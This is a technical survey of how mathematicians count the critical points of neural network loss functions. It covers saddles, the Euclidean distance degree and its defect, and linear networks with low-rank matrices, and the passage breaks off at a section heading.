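# Counting Critical Points of Neural Network Loss Functions

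## What is a critical point of a loss, and why count them?

The loss function of a neural network measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data for a given choice of weights, the network's adjustable numbers. A critical point is a choice of weights at which every first derivative of the loss is zero. It may be a minimum, a maximum, or a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps that lower the loss, and the steps shrink to zero only at critical points. Mathematicians and physicists have therefore tried to work out how many critical points a given network's loss has, and of what kind.

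Most counts come from two fields. Algebraic geometers study networks whose outputs are polynomials in the weights. The critical points of such a network solve a system of polynomial equations, and algebra can sometimes give the exact number of solutions. Statistical physicists treat the loss as a random function and estimate how many critical points it has on average. In many models, this average grows exponentially with the number of weights. For networks that neither theory covers, researchers search for critical points by computer.

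### Gradient descent and where it stops

Suppose a network with weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ) computes the function f_w, and the training data are pairs of an input x and a desired output y. A common loss is the squared error L(w), the sum of ‖f_w(x) − y‖² over all the pairs. The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of the n partial derivatives of L. It points in the direction of fastest increase, so gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, repeatedly replacing w by w − α∇L(w) with a small step size α. This step leaves the weights unchanged exactly when ∇L(w) = 0, that is, when w is a critical point of L.

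A training run whose loss has levelled off is not necessarily at a critical point. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, tracked the weights during training and found evidence that they keep moving a long way through nearly flat regions of the loss surface after the loss has levelled off.

The shape of the loss near a critical point depends on the Hessian H, the n × n matrix of second partial derivatives. A small displacement v from the point changes the loss by about ½vᵀHv. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along n perpendicular directions, positive where the loss curves upward and negative where it curves downward. The number of negative eigenvalues is the index of the critical point. If no eigenvalue is zero, the point is nondegenerate, and it is a minimum if the index is 0, a maximum if the index is n, and a saddle otherwise. If some eigenvalue is zero, the point is degenerate,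 and classifying it may require higher derivatives. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) describes the many forms of degenerate critical points as a "rich zoo".

A saddle with at least one negative eigenvalue is a strict saddle, and gradient descent from a random start almost never ends at one. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, explain why with the quadratic loss ½wᵀHw, where H is diagonal with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. Each step multiplies the i-th coordinate by 1 − αλᵢ, where α is the step size. For small α, this factor is below 1 when λᵢ is positive, so the coordinate shrinks, and above 1 when λᵢ is negative, so it grows. Descent therefore reaches the saddle only if it starts with a coordinate of exactly zero in every downward direction, which has probability zero. Lee and colleagues prove the same for any smooth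 loss whose curvature stays below some bound K, provided that α is less than 1/K and there are at most countably many saddles. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, extended the result to curves and surfaces of saddles. They also relaxed the curvature bound, which even a cubic polynomial violates, by requiring it only on a convex region that descent never leaves.

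These theorems do not cover non-strict saddles, which have no negative eigenvalue. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, give the example ½(xyz − 1)², whose second derivatives are all zero at the origin. The index there is therefore 0, but the loss falls if x, y and z all increase together and rises if they all decrease together. Non-strict saddles can slow training badly. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, trained a five-layer linear network on random data with Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent. They started near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam soon left the strict saddles, but near the non-strict ones it typically spent many passes through the data on a plateau, which an observer could easily mistake for the global minimum.

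### A network with two weights

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. If it is linear, it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and so computes the function x ↦ abx. With a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

Its partial derivatives are ∂L/∂a = 2b(ab − 1) and ∂L/∂b = 2a(ab − 1). Both are zero only when ab = 1 or a = b = 0, so the critical set is a hyperbola together with the origin. Every point on the hyperbola is a global minimum, because the loss there is zero and a square cannot be negative. At the origin the loss is 1 and the Hessian has rows (0, −2) and (−2, 0), with eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the origin is a strict saddle of index 1. Moving away from the origin, the loss at first falls along the line a = b, where L(t, t) = (t² − 1)², and rises along the line a = −b, where L(t, −t) = (t² + 1)².

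Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the motion of gradient descent on this loss, up to constants, in the limit of very small steps. The quantity a² − b² stays constant, so the weights move along a curve until they reach the hyperbola of minima. For example, a start at (2, 0) ends near (2.06, 0.49). Only starts on the line a + b = 0 lead to the saddle. Starting close to the saddle slows descent only a little. If a = b and the weights move at a speed equal to the size of the gradient, ab takes 2.3 units of time to rise from 0.01 to 0.99, and 4.6 units to rise from one millionth to 0.99.

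### Weights and functions

There is something odd about the origin. The network there computes the zero function, and a slightly larger multiplier would fit the data better, yet gradient descent cannot move. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, explain such cases by splitting the loss into two maps:

weights → functions → loss.

The map μ takes weights w to the function that the network computes with them, and ℓ takes that function to its loss, so L(w) = ℓ(μ(w)). The set of all functions that an architecture can express is its function space, or neuromanifold. A critical point of L is pure if its function is a smooth point of the function space and a critical point of ℓ on that space. Otherwise it is spurious, and arises from the way weights parameterize functions.

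The function space of the two-weight network is a line, with one point for each value of the multiplier p = ab. The loss on that line is ℓ(p) = (p − 1)², whose only critical point is p = 1. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂a = ℓ′(p)·b and ∂L/∂b = ℓ′(p)·a. Both derivatives vanish on the hyperbola because ℓ′(p) is zero there, so the minima are pure. At the origin ℓ′(p) is −2, and the derivatives vanish only because a and b are both zero, so the saddle is spurious.

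Weights that give the same function as a critical point are not always critical themselves. The point (0.1, 0) also gives the zero function, but the gradient there is (0, −0.2), so gradient descent moves away from it. A critical point is pure if every choice of weights that gives the same function is also critical. Trager and colleagues use this distinction to show that a critical point is a saddle if there are non-critical weights arbitrarily close to it that give the same function. If the point were a local minimum, the non-critical weights close enough to it would be local minima too, because they have the same loss. But every local minimum is critical, so this is impossible. The same reasoning rules out a local maximum.

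Many papers on optimization use "spurious local minimum" for a local minimum whose loss is above the global minimum. This report calls that a bad local minimum and uses "spurious" differently. Trager and colleagues prove that in linear networks with a smooth convex loss, every bad local minimum is pure, and so not spurious in this report's sense.

Pure critical points other than global minima arise when the function space is curved. For example, if the function space were a circle and the loss were the squared distance to a point off its centre, both the nearest and farthest points on the circle would be critical. The function space of the two-weight network is a straight line, so its only pure critical points are global minima. Larger linear networks can have whole families of spurious critical points. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example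 in which a and b are replaced by 2 × 2 matrices and the target by the identity matrix. The loss still has a single critical point on the function space. In the eight-dimensional space of weights, the critical set has three parts: the origin, a four-dimensional set of weights that reproduce the identity exactly, and a four-dimensional family of spurious points at which both matrices have rank 1.

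### Two hopes behind counting

One reason to count critical points is the hope that their number measures how hard a network is to train. The intuition, from *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025), is that finding the global minimum can be hard in a rugged landscape but is easy in a convex one. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) made the idea more precise for neural networks in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. At a critical point of a typical random function of many variables, the chance that every direction curves upward is exponentially small, unless the function's value there is close to its global minimum. Critical points with high loss are therefore nearly all saddles, and their index, defined in that paper as the fraction of negative eigenvalues rather than the number, grows with the loss. Dauphin and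 colleagues attributed slow training to the plateaus around these saddles.

Algebraists have a similar hope. Marchetti and colleagues describe their count of critical points, the Euclidean distance degree, as an intuitive measure of how complex it is to find the nearest point in function space. That seems right if the goal is to list every critical point and pick the best, but gradient descent only has to find one good critical point.

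The other hope is that training ends at the most common kind of critical point. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) related the loss of a much simplified network to the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. In that model, the number of local minima outside a band just above the global minimum decreases exponentially as the network grows. They conjectured that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, converges to this band. If so, one could predict the quality of a trained network by counting the minima at each level of loss.

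Each hope depends on an assumption that counting critical points can't establish. Saddles make training hard only if descent passes near them and spends a long time there, and it may do neither. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) gives an example in which every stationary point where both neurons have nonzero weights is a strict saddle, except the target solution, yet descent reaches the target from almost every starting point. A count of minima is useful only if descent reaches each kind of minimum roughly in proportion to how many there are, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Kent-Dobias (2024), in *Conditioning the complexity of random landscapes on marginal optima*, points out that algorithms tend to end at marginal optima, which have many nearly flat directions, even though these are often a vanishingly small fraction of all optima.

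### How many is "how many"?

We can test either hope only if the number of critical points is well defined, and it is not obvious what that number is for the two-weight network.

| Object of the count | Number for (ab − 1)² |
|---|---|
| Critical points in function space | 1 |
| Critical points in weight space | infinitely many |
| Isolated critical points in weight space | 1, the saddle |
| Connected pieces of the critical set, real weights | 3 |
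| Connected pieces of the critical set, complex weights | 2 |

All of these are correct. The minima form a curve because the network computes the same function when a doubles and b halves, and symmetries of this sort are common in neural networks. Anyone who counts in weight space must therefore count connected components instead of points, or else change the loss. A small penalty on large weights breaks this particular curve into isolated points. Nonlinear networks can also have curves and surfaces of minima. The method of *Algebraic Approach to Ridge-Regularized Mean Squared Error Minimization* (2025), which treats a very small network with ReLU units, can identify both isolated minima and connected sets of them.

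How complicated a landscape looks also depends on whether the count includes all critical points or only the minima. A simple learning model in *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) has N hidden features, one along each coordinate axis, and a minimum in both directions along each axis, which makes 2N minima. Every direction that mixes two or more features equally has a maximum or a saddle, and the number of saddles is on the order of 3^N. For N = 3 there are 6 minima, 8 maxima and 12 saddles. For N = 10 there are 20 minima and 58,004 saddles. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) counts critical points separately by their number of descending directions, and treats the number of local minima as particularly relevant to training.

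The last choice is whether to count real or complex critical points. Only real weights can occur in a computer, but the number of real critical points can change with the data. The number of complex ones is the same for almost all data, so algebraic geometers usually count those, and they do so in function space, where each curve of equivalent weights becomes a single point.

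## What does the Euclidean distance degree count?

Training with squared error is a nearest-point problem. A network's function space lies inside a larger space of functions, where the data determine a target. Up to a constant, the loss is the squared distance from this target to the function the network computes. *The Euclidean Distance Degree of an Algebraic Variety* (Draisma, Horobeţ and colleagues, 2013) introduced a way to count the critical points of such problems, which also arise in computer vision and control theory. The Euclidean distance degree (ED degree) of an algebraic variety is the number of complex critical points of the squared distance from a generic target to the smooth part of the variety.

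### Varieties, smooth points and generic targets

An algebraic variety is the set of solutions of finitely many polynomial equations. A circle is a variety, and so is the set of 2 × 2 matrices with determinant zero. If a network's outputs are polynomials in both its inputs and its weights, a finite list of coefficients describes each function in its function space. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, polynomial equations and inequalities describe which lists the network can produce. Algebraists usually drop the inequalities. For example, the network x ↦ a²x can multiply its input only by numbers p ≥ 0. These form a half-line, and dropping the inequality leaves the whole line. The smallest variety that contains the function space is called the network's neurovariety.

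Around most of its points, a variety looks more and more like a flat space, called the tangent space, as one zooms in. These points are smooth. The others are singular, and the variety can have a cusp, a crossing, or the tip of a cone there. We can distinguish the two kinds using the derivatives of the defining equations. For the circle, the gradient of x² + y² − 1 is (2x, 2y), which is never zero on the circle, so every point is smooth. For the variety of matrices with rows (a, b) and (c, d) and determinant zero, the gradient of ad − bc is (d, −c, −b, a). This is zero only at the zero matrix, which is therefore the only singular point.

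A smooth point is critical for the squared distance to a target if the line from the point to the target is perpendicular to the tangent space. The number of critical points, counting complex ones, is the same for all generic targets. "Generic" here means that the exceptional targets all satisfy some fixed polynomial equation. The exceptional targets therefore have measure zero, so a target with random noise in every coordinate is generic with probability 1.

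### Two distances on a circle

For the circle x² + y² = 1 and a target (u, v), the critical points of the ordinary distance lie on the line through the target and the centre. This line crosses the circle twice, at the nearest point and the farthest, so the ED degree is 2.

Marchetti, Connelly and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Points of Degenerate Metrics on Algebraic Varieties*, compare this with a distance that gives errors in x four times the weight, 4(x − u)² + (y − v)². At a critical point on the circle, the gradient of this loss is a multiple λ of the gradient of x² + y². The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier. After division by 2, the two coordinates of the condition are

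4(x − u) = λx and y − v = λy,

so x = 4u/(4 − λ) and y = v/(1 − λ). Substituting these into the equation of the circle and clearing the denominators gives

16u²(1 − λ)² + v²(4 − λ)² = (4 − λ)²(1 − λ)².

This quartic equation in λ has four solutions for a generic target, and each gives one critical point. With equal weights, both denominators would be 1 − λ, and the equation would reduce to u² + v² = (1 − λ)², which has only two solutions.

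For the target (0.3, 0.5), all four critical points are real:

| Critical point | Loss | Kind, on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| (0.34, 0.94) | 0.20 | global minimum |
| (0.49, −0.87) | 2.03 | bad local minimum |
| (0.96, −0.29) | 2.35 | local maximum |
| (−0.99, −0.12) | 7.07 | global maximum |

Changing the weights has created a bad local minimum. If the circle were the function space of a network, gradient descent could end there. If the target moves to (1.5, 0.5), only two critical points remain real, near (0.99, 0.16) and (−1.00, −0.06). The other two become a complex pair, with x ≈ 2.01 ± 0.19i and y ≈ −0.22 ± 1.74i, and the bad local minimum disappears.

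Somewhere between these two targets, two real critical points merge. The targets at which critical points merge form the ED discriminant. Draisma and colleagues computed it for the ordinary distance to the ellipse x² + 4y² = 4, which is the same problem with the x-coordinate doubled. In the circle's coordinates, their curve is

(16u² + v² − 9)³ + 3888u²v² = 0.

It is a four-pointed star with its tips at (±¾, 0) and (0, ±3). Targets inside the star have four real critical points, compared with two for targets outside. Draisma and colleagues also drew targets for the ellipse from a standard normal distribution and found an average of about 3.05 real critical points, so slightly more than half of the targets were inside the star.

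### Why the complex count is constant

A polynomial of degree four always has four complex roots, if repeated roots count more than once. Similarly, the number of complex critical points on a variety is the same for every generic target. The number can change only at bad targets, where critical points merge, go to infinity or reach a singular point. These targets satisfy a polynomial equation. Over the complex numbers, one equation is two real conditions, because both the real and the imaginary part must be zero. Two real conditions cannot divide a space into separate regions, just as a curve cannot divide three-dimensional space. Any two generic targets are therefore connected by a path that avoids the bad ones. As the target moves along this path, the critical points move with it, and none of them can appear, vanish or merge.

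The ED discriminant can divide the space of real targets into separate regions, as it does for the ellipse, so a path between two real targets may have to cross it. When two real critical points meet at the crossing, they become a complex conjugate pair, so the number of real critical points typically changes by two.

The ED degree is useful even to someone who wants only the real critical points because, as Marchetti, Connelly and colleagues point out, it certifies when a search is complete. Once a solver has found as many complex critical points as the ED degree, it has found them all, and one can discard those that are not real. A search for real points alone usually has no such stopping test.

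The ED degree of a line, a plane or any other flat space is 1, because the perpendicular from the target meets the space at exactly one point. Curved varieties have more critical points. A general plane curve of degree d, for example, has ED degree d². Another example is a variety that m parameters describe through general polynomials of degree d, with more polynomials than parameters. The squared distance then has degree 2d in the parameters, so setting its m partial derivatives to zero gives m equations of degree 2d − 1. By Bézout's theorem, m general equations have as many solutions as the product of their degrees, so the ED degree is (2d − 1)^m. For quadratic polynomials in ten parameters, that is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The polynomials that a neural network produces are far from general, and for them the formula is only an upper bound.

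In *Euclidean Distance Degree of Projective Varieties*, Maxim, Rodriguez and Wang (2019) describe the ED degree as a good indicator of how long it takes to solve the nearest-point problem exactly by computing every critical point.

### Generic distances and polar degrees

The ED degree depends on the distance as well as on the variety. Any quadratic expression in the coordinates that is positive for every nonzero vector defines a squared distance, and almost all such distances give the same count, called the generic ED degree. No nondegenerate quadratic distance gives a larger count. For the circle, the generic ED degree is 4. The distance with weights 4 and 1 gives this count, but the ordinary distance gives a smaller one. Graziani (2026) notes in *On the Euclidean Distance Degree of Shallow Polynomial Networks* that the count may fall when the distance is compatible with the symmetries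 of the variety. For instance, the circle and the ordinary distance are both unchanged by rotation.

If a variety is defined by homogeneous equations, in which every term has the same degree, its generic ED degree is the sum of its polar degrees. These are whole numbers that describe how the variety's tangent spaces meet linear spaces. Such a variety is a cone, meaning that if it contains a point, it contains the line through that point and the origin. The polar degrees are defined in projective space, where each line through the origin is a single point. They count pairs (x, H) in which x is a smooth point of the variety and H is a hyperplane that contains the tangent space at x. Each polar degree is the number of these pairs for which x lies in one general linear space and H contains another. The difference between the dimensions of the two spaces is fixed so that the number is finite,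 and each possible pair of dimensions gives one polar degree.

A plane curve has only two polar degrees. One is the number of points where a general line meets the curve, and the other is the number of tangent lines that pass through a general point. Both counts include complex points and lines. For the circle, or strictly for the cone x² + y² = z² that contains it as a slice, both numbers are 2, so their sum is 4.

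Draisma and colleagues proved that the sum gives the ED degree for any distance in sufficiently general position relative to the cone. If a variety is not a cone, one can add a variable to make its equations homogeneous, but the sum is then only an upper bound on the ED degree. The circle attains this bound, but the surface z = xy has ED degree 5 for the ordinary distance, and its polar degrees sum to 6.

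### How squared error becomes a distance

Suppose that a network's outputs are polynomials of degree at most D in its inputs. Let ν(x) be the column of all monomials in x up to that degree. For a single input, this is (1, x, x², …, x^D). The network's function can then be written as f(x) = Wν(x), where the matrix W has one row of coefficients for each output. Let A be the matrix whose columns are ν(x) for the training inputs, and let B be the matrix whose columns are the desired outputs. The squared error over the whole training set is

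‖WA − B‖²,

the sum of the squares of all the entries of WA − B.

Marchetti, Connelly and colleagues turn this into a distance with the target U = BA⁺, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. If the examples are numerous and varied enough for AAᵀ to have an inverse, A⁺ equals Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. U is then the solution of ordinary polynomial regression, the best fit by any polynomials of degree D, whether or not the network can express them. A short calculation gives (UA − B)Aᵀ = 0. The cross term therefore disappears when we expand the square:

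‖WA − B‖² = ‖(W − U)A + (UA − B)‖² = ‖(W − U)A‖² + ‖UA − B‖².

The last term does not depend on W. The term before it equals tr((W − U)AAᵀ(W − U)ᵀ), which is the squared distance between W and U, weighted by AAᵀ. Training therefore means looking for the function nearest to the regression solution among those the network can express.

Stacking the rows of W gives one long vector. The matrix of the quadratic form on this vector is I ⊗ AAᵀ, which has one copy of AAᵀ on the diagonal for each output and zeros elsewhere. This form is never fully generic, however much data there are, except in the trivial case of a linear model with one output. All the blocks are equal, no term mixes two outputs, and entries repeat within each block. For example, with a single input and D = 2, the entry for the monomials 1 and x² and the entry for x and x are both the sum of x² over the data. Squared error can therefore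 have fewer critical points than the generic ED degree, but it cannot have more unless it has infinitely many.

The target U is not restricted in this way when AAᵀ is invertible. Any matrix U can then be obtained by choosing suitable desired outputs, so noisy outputs make U generic. With fewer examples than monomials, AAᵀ has a nonzero kernel, and the loss no longer determines a single target.

### Why some distances give fewer critical points

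A single neuron shows how the training inputs can change the count. Let it have two inputs and cube their weighted sum, so that it computes f(x) = (t₁x₁ + t₂x₂)³. Expanding the squared error gives

L(t) = q(t) − 2h(t) + constant.

Here q(t) is the sum of (t₁x₁ + t₂x₂)⁶ over the training inputs, and h(t) is the sum of (t₁x₁ + t₂x₂)³y over the training pairs. At a critical point, the gradient of q is twice the gradient of h, so the two gradients are parallel:

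q₁h₂ = q₂h₁,

where the subscripts denote partial derivatives. The derivatives of q have degree 5 and those of h have degree 2, so this equation has degree 7. It determines seven ratios t₁ : t₂. For each ratio, the condition that one gradient is exactly twice the other fixes the scale of the function, so there are seven critical functions. The polar degrees give the same answer. In projective space, the neuron's function space is a curve called the twisted cubic. It meets a general plane in three points, and four of its tangent lines meet a general line.

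Suppose the training inputs are five equally spaced points on a circle around the origin. The sum q(t) is then a multiple of (t₁² + t₂²)³. Both of its derivatives contain the factor (t₁² + t₂²)², which has degree 4 and cancels from the equation. The remaining equation, t₁h₂ = t₂h₁, has degree 3, so the neuron has only three critical functions. The architecture and the number of examples needed to determine the target are unchanged. Draisma and colleagues obtained the same two numbers, 7 and 3, by scaling the coordinates of the twisted cubic in two ways. For symmetric 3 × 3 matrices of rank 1, they found 13 critical points if each pair of equal off-diagonal entries counts once in the distance, and 3 if it counts twice.

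The cancelled factor is zero when t₁ : t₂ is 1 : i or 1 : −i. At these ratios q(t) is zero, so the neuron's function has length zero without being the zero function. This is possible because the squared length of a complex vector is defined here as a sum of squares, without absolute values. The vectors of length zero form the isotropic quadric. Its only real point is the origin, but its position relative to the variety determines the number of critical points. The neuron's curve crosses the quadric at six different points for generic inputs, but for the five equally spaced inputs it touches the quadric at only two points, and critical points are lost there.

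The circle loses critical points in a similar way. Far from the origin, the complex points of x² + y² = 1 approach the directions (1, i) and (1, −i), which have length zero for the ordinary distance. If errors in x have weight c, and c decreases from 4 to 1, two of the four critical points go to infinity in these two directions, leaving only two at c = 1.

The ED defect is the number of missing points, or the generic ED degree minus the actual one. The name comes from *Defect of Euclidean distance degree* (2019). The defect is 4 for the neuron with equally spaced inputs and 2 for the circle with the ordinary distance. Maxim, Rodriguez and Wang (2026) note in *Euclidean distance degree defect of singular projective varieties* that the defect is never negative and is substantial for many varieties in optimization, engineering and statistics. Their formula computes it from the places where the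 variety fails to cross the isotropic quadric cleanly. The generic ED degree is usually easier to calculate than the actual one, so it can be quicker to find the generic value and subtract the defect.

The ED degree can be computed more directly using topology. In *The Euclidean Distance Degree of Smooth Complex Projective Varieties* (2017), Aluffi and Harris proved that the ED degree of a smooth variety is, up to sign, the Euler characteristic of what remains after removing its points on the isotropic quadric and on a general hyperplane. For the neuron, the possible ratios t₁ : t₂, including complex ratios and infinity, form a sphere, which has Euler characteristic 2. Removing a point lowers this by 1. For generic inputs, the hyperplane removes three points and the quadric removes six, leaving 2 − 3 − 6 = −7, so the ED degree is 7. For the equally spaced inputs, the quadric removes only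 two, leaving 2 − 3 − 2 = −3, so the ED degree is 3. Maxim, Rodriguez and Wang (2019) extended the theorem to singular varieties, using weights that depend on the singularities.

### Likelihood instead of squared error

Networks that output probabilities usually train with the cross-entropy loss, and minimizing it is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the data. The maximum likelihood degree, or ML degree, is the number of complex critical points of the likelihood for generic data. It can differ from the ED degree of the same variety. Draisma and colleagues compare the two by fitting a table with proportional rows to a 2 × 2 table of counts with rows (3, 5) and (7, 11). The likelihood has one critical point, so the ML degree is 1. Each entry of the fitted table is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total, which makes the top left entry 8 × 10/26, or about 3.08.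 The squared distance has two critical points, found by solving a quadratic equation, so the ED degree is 2. The top left entry of the nearest table is about 3.11.

The ML degree suits models whose probabilities are polynomials, or ratios of polynomials, in the weights. Most classifiers use a softmax layer, whose probabilities don't have this form because they contain exponentials.

### What the ED degree bounds and what it omits

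For any target, generic or not, the ED degree is an upper bound on the number of isolated real critical points on the smooth part of the variety, and therefore on the number of isolated local minima there. The bound is often loose. Draisma and colleagues studied a variety from control theory that marks the border between stable and unstable polynomials of degree 6. Its ED degree is 18, but they found an average of only about 3.5 real critical points for targets drawn from a normal distribution.

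The ED degree excludes singular points, even when one is the nearest point to the target. The cardioid (x² + y² + x)² = x² + y² is a heart-shaped curve with a cusp at the origin and ED degree 3. For targets inside a smaller heart-shaped curve, only one of the three critical points is real, and it is the point of the cardioid farthest from the target. The nearest point is the cusp. For the cubic neuron, the zero function is a singular point. The weights t = 0 are a critical point of the loss for every data set, and a non-strict saddle for generic data, but they are not among the seven critical points or the three.

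The count also leaves out the boundary of the function space, because it ignores inequalities. Suppose we train the network x ↦ a²x to multiply by −1, using the single example x = 1. The loss is (a² + 1)², and its minimum is at a = 0, where the multiplier p = a² is at the end of the half-line p ≥ 0. The neurovariety is the whole line, and its ED degree is 1. The count includes only the critical point p = −1, which no real weight can produce, and leaves out p = 0, where training ends.

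The ED degree also excludes spurious critical points. For example, the two-weight network x ↦ abx has ED degree 1, which does not include the saddle at the origin. A network with a small ED degree can therefore still have many saddles in the space of weights.

The ED degree also counts critical points of every kind without distinguishing them. On the circle with weights 4 and 1, there are two minima and two maxima if all four critical points are real, and one of each if only two are real. Minima and maxima alternate around a circle, so the number of real critical points determines the number of minima there. Varieties of higher dimension can also have saddles, so counting the minima requires finding the critical points and examining the curvature at each.

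## How many critical points does a fully connected linear network have?

A linear network has no activation functions: each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If the network is fully connected, every entry of every matrix is adjustable. A network with h layers computes

x ↦ W_h ⋯ W₂W₁x,

so it can express only linear functions, however many layers it has. Practitioners rarely use such networks for this reason, as *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) points out. The loss is still not convex in the weights, though, and theorists have long used linear networks to ask whether depth creates bad local minima. These networks also have an exact formula for the number of critical functions, which holds for every depth and width.

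### Matrices of bounded rank

A linear network's function is the single matrix W = W_h ⋯ W₁. The rank of a product is at most the rank of any of its factors, so W has rank at most r, where r is the number of neurons in the narrowest layer, counting the input and output layers. The network can express every such matrix, because each one is the product of a matrix with r columns and a matrix with r rows, and any other layers can pass the r numbers along unchanged.

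Algebraists call the set of matrices of rank at most r a determinantal variety, because a matrix belongs to it exactly when all its (r + 1) × (r + 1) subdeterminants are zero. These equations define the set without any inequalities, so the function space and the neurovariety are the same. For a network with d inputs and d′ outputs, the variety has dimension r(d + d′ − r). If r is smaller than both d and d′, its singular points are the matrices of rank less than r. For example, the 3 × 3 matrices of rank at most 1 form a five-dimensional variety in a nine-dimensional space, and its only singular point is the zero matrix.

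Trager and colleagues call an architecture filling if its narrowest layer is the input or the output. The function space then contains all d′ × d matrices and is flat. If some hidden layer is narrower than both, the architecture is non-filling and its function space is curved. For example, a network with three inputs and three outputs is filling if its hidden layer has five neurons and non-filling if that layer has one.

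### Keeping r of the m singular values

Squared error on a large enough training set is, up to a constant, the squared distance from W to the regression solution U, weighted by AAᵀ, where the columns of A are the training inputs. Here the weighting does not affect the number of critical points. If P is the symmetric square root of AAᵀ, the loss is

‖WP − T‖² + constant, where T = UP.

Multiplying a matrix by the invertible matrix P does not change its rank, so the critical points correspond one to one with those of the ordinary distance from T to the matrices of rank at most r.

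The singular value decomposition gives these points. It writes T as a sum

T = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_m u_m v_mᵀ,

where m is the smaller of the numbers of inputs and outputs. The vectors u₁, …, u_m are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and so are v₁, …, v_m. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_m are never negative. According to the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the first r terms gives the nearest matrix of rank at most r. Draisma and colleagues describe all the other critical points too: they are the matrices that keep any r of the m terms. If the singular values are positive and all different, as they are for generic data, the number of critical points is "m choose r", or m!/(r!(m − r)!).

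The proof starts from the fact that, at a critical point W of rank r, the error T − W is perpendicular to the variety's tangent space at W. This means the columns of T − W are perpendicular to the columns of W, and likewise for the rows. The singular value decompositions of W and T − W therefore combine into one for T. If the singular values of T are all different, the terms of this decomposition are unique, so W must be a sum of r of them.

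The loss at a critical point, leaving out the constant, is the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values. Trager and colleagues also computed the index. It is the number of pairs of a kept term and an omitted term in which the omitted one has the larger singular value. For example, let T be the diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2 and 1, and let r = 1:

| Critical matrix | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
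| diag(3, 0, 0) | 2² + 1² = 5 | 0 |
| diag(0, 2, 0) | 3² + 1² = 10 | 1 |
| diag(0, 0, 1) | 3² + 2² = 13 | 2 |

The matrix diag(0, 2, 0) is a saddle because we can rotate its one term towards the omitted term with singular value 3. Along the path that Trager and colleagues use, the loss falls steadily from 10, through 7.75 halfway, to 5 at diag(3, 0, 0). A similar rotation lowers the loss whenever a critical point omits a larger singular value than one it keeps. Only the matrix that keeps the r largest singular values has no such rotation, so it is the only local minimum. The point with index 2 is also a saddle rather than a maximum, because the loss curves upward in the other three dimensions of the variety.

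An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. If the data have mean zero, each rank-r critical function of a linear autoencoder projects the data onto r of their principal components, the perpendicular directions that statisticians use to summarize variation. The global minimum uses the r components with the most variation. A linear autoencoder with ten inputs and three hidden neurons has 120 critical functions of rank 3, and one with 100 inputs and 50 hidden neurons has about 10²⁹ of rank 50. In each case, only one of these functions is a local minimum.

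All these critical points are real for every generic real target, which is unusual. The ED discriminant consists of the targets with two equal singular values. Two singular values of a real matrix are equal only when its entries satisfy two independent equations. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix has equal singular values only if its rows are (a, b) and (−b, a), or (a, b) and (b, −a). Two independent equations cannot divide the space of real targets into separate regions, so the number of real critical points is the same for every generic real target. The circle with the ordinary distance is similar, because its only exceptional real target is the centre.

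### Critical functions of lower rank

The ED degree does not count the critical points in weight space whose matrices have rank less than r. Trager and colleagues show that if critical weights produce a matrix of rank e, this matrix is a critical point among the matrices of rank at most e. It therefore keeps e of the m terms. Every choice of e terms occurs, for example when e neurons in each hidden layer carry the terms and all the weights into and out of the other neurons are zero.

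Adding up the possibilities for e from 0 to r gives the total number of critical functions. For a network with three inputs and three outputs, the numbers are:

| Narrowest width r | Critical functions of rank r | Of lower rank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Each of these functions comes from infinitely many choices of weights. A filling network has 2^m critical functions in total, because each term can be present or absent. The network x ↦ abx has m = 1, so it has two critical functions, the target and the zero function. A product of two 2 × 2 matrices has four for a generic target. The identity matrix is not generic because its two singular values are equal, and when it is the target, a circle of rank-1 critical functions replaces the usual two.

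The critical points of lower rank are spurious, and for generic data they are all saddles. For example, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero in a network with one hidden layer, none of them affects the loss to first order. If the incoming weights are instead small but nonzero, the network still computes the same function, but changing the outgoing weights can now reduce the error, so the gradient is no longer zero. Such weights exist arbitrarily close to the original point, so that point is a saddle. Trager and colleagues extend this argument to any number of layers.

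Depth does affect the shape of these saddles. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that with one hidden layer every saddle is strict, under mild conditions on the data. With two or more hidden layers, some saddles are non-strict. The smallest such network has the loss ½(xyz − 1)², which has a non-strict saddle at the origin. Non-strict saddles can occur only where the product of the matrices between the first and last layers, W_{h−1} ⋯ W₂, has rank less than the narrowest hidden width. In the example, this product is the single weight y, which is zero at the origin.

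### Why there are no bad local minima

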